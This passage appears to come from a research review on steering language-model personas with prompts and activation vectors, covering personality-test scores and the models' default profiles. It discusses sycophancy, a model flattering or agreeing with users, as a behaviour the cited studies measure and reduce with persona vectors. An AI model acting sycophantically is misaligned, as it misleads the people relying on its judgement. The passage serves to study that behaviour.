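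Sycophancy is a better test, because Han and colleagues found that an agreeable persona in the prompt had little or no effect on it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* steers with vectors for whole roles, each computed as the difference between the model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its default assistant. Vectors for critical roles reduced sycophancy about as much as a vector made from sycophantic answers. The paper also tests ten random vectors at the same strength as a control, because any large disturbance might make a model less sycophantic. The result suggests that a general persona can change a specific behaviour if it is applied to the model's internal states. It can't be compared directly with Han and colleagues' result, because the two studies used different models, personas and tests.

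Steering has some of the same weaknesses as prompting. The vector comes from the model's answers when prompted to show the trait, so if the model softens its anxious answers, the difference between the two averages will contain less anxiety. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a similar problem with evil, which was an ordinary persona direction in one open model but was entangled with safety in another, where the usual contrast between prompts wasn't enough to recover it. The paper also cites a proof that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, so a vector that makes a model sound anxious isn't necessarily the model's representation of anxiety. Steering also requires access to the model's internal states, which most commercial services don't provide.

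### Missing knowledge or the pull of the default

A prompt could fail because the model doesn't know what the trait involves, or because its training as an assistant pulls it back to its default profile. If the model lacks this knowledge, rewording the prompt shouldn't help. This fits the models with about 1 billion parameters, whose scores Dai and colleagues could barely change with any prompt. To rule out that these models merely follow instructions badly, they told Gemma 3 1B directly to choose the option that shows the trait, and its scores fell. But a model that follows instructions badly would fail this test too, so the cause could still be either missing knowledge or poor instruction-following.

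Llama 3.1 8B could clearly already represent neuroticism, because its neuroticism score rose from 0.43 to 0.87 when only the description changed. Activation steering supports the same conclusion, since a persona vector is derived from the model's own activations and contains nothing that the model didn't already represent.

A model's default personality explains more of the failures at this size. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 8B showed neuroticism less than any other trait, and ordinary prompts changed it least reliably. Bai and colleagues saw DeepSeek's neuroticism rise from extremely low to moderate when a profile included details that called for it. They think that detail leaves a model less room for its own preferences. When a model also writes the profile, those preferences affect both the description and the answers. This would explain why the characters that the model expanded from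 census facts were so agreeable and calm.

Safety training is one possible source of the default, but the evidence is poor. Rajput and colleagues repeated their experiment with uncensored versions of three models and found no significant improvement, but all the versions scored so close to chance that the comparison could hardly have detected one.

Some failures that look like a pull towards the model's default personality may come from weak wording. With Li and colleagues' one-sentence prompt, Llama 3 70B averaged 5.0 on the BFI for high levels of a trait but only 1.6 for low ones. Its neuroticism scores were also 5.0 and 1.6, whereas a pull towards a flattering profile should have made low neuroticism easier to produce than high. The prompt's "low" may have worked more like "fairly low", since adjectives such as "calm" and "relaxed" brought the score down to 1.0. The smaller Llama 3 8B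 did show signs of a pull, averaging 4.1 for high neuroticism, compared with 4.8 to 5.0 for high levels of the other four traits.
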